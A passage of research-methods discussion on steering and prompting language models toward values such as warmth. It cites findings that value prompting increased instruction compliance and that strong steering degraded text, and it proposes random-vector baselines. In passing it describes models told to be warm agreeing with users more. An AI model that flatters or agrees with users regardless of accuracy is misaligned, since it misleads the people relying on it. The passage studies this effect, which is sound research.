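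Steering and prompting can also change more than the intended value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* found that the internal effects specific to prompting a value made models more compliant with instructions, even in unrelated tasks such as translation. If a model told to be warm agrees with users more, the cause might therefore be greater compliance rather than warmth.

Strong steering also damages the text. In *Model vs. User*, writing quality declined steadily as steering strength increased. A garbled reply will score low on rigor whichever value the researchers meant to strengthen, so a fall in rigor under strong steering toward warmth is weak evidence that warmth caused it. Steering with a random vector of the same strength would provide a baseline. If rigor falls just as far, the cause is damage from steering rather than warmth. Testing several strengths would also help, because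 warmth may rise well before rigor begins to fall.
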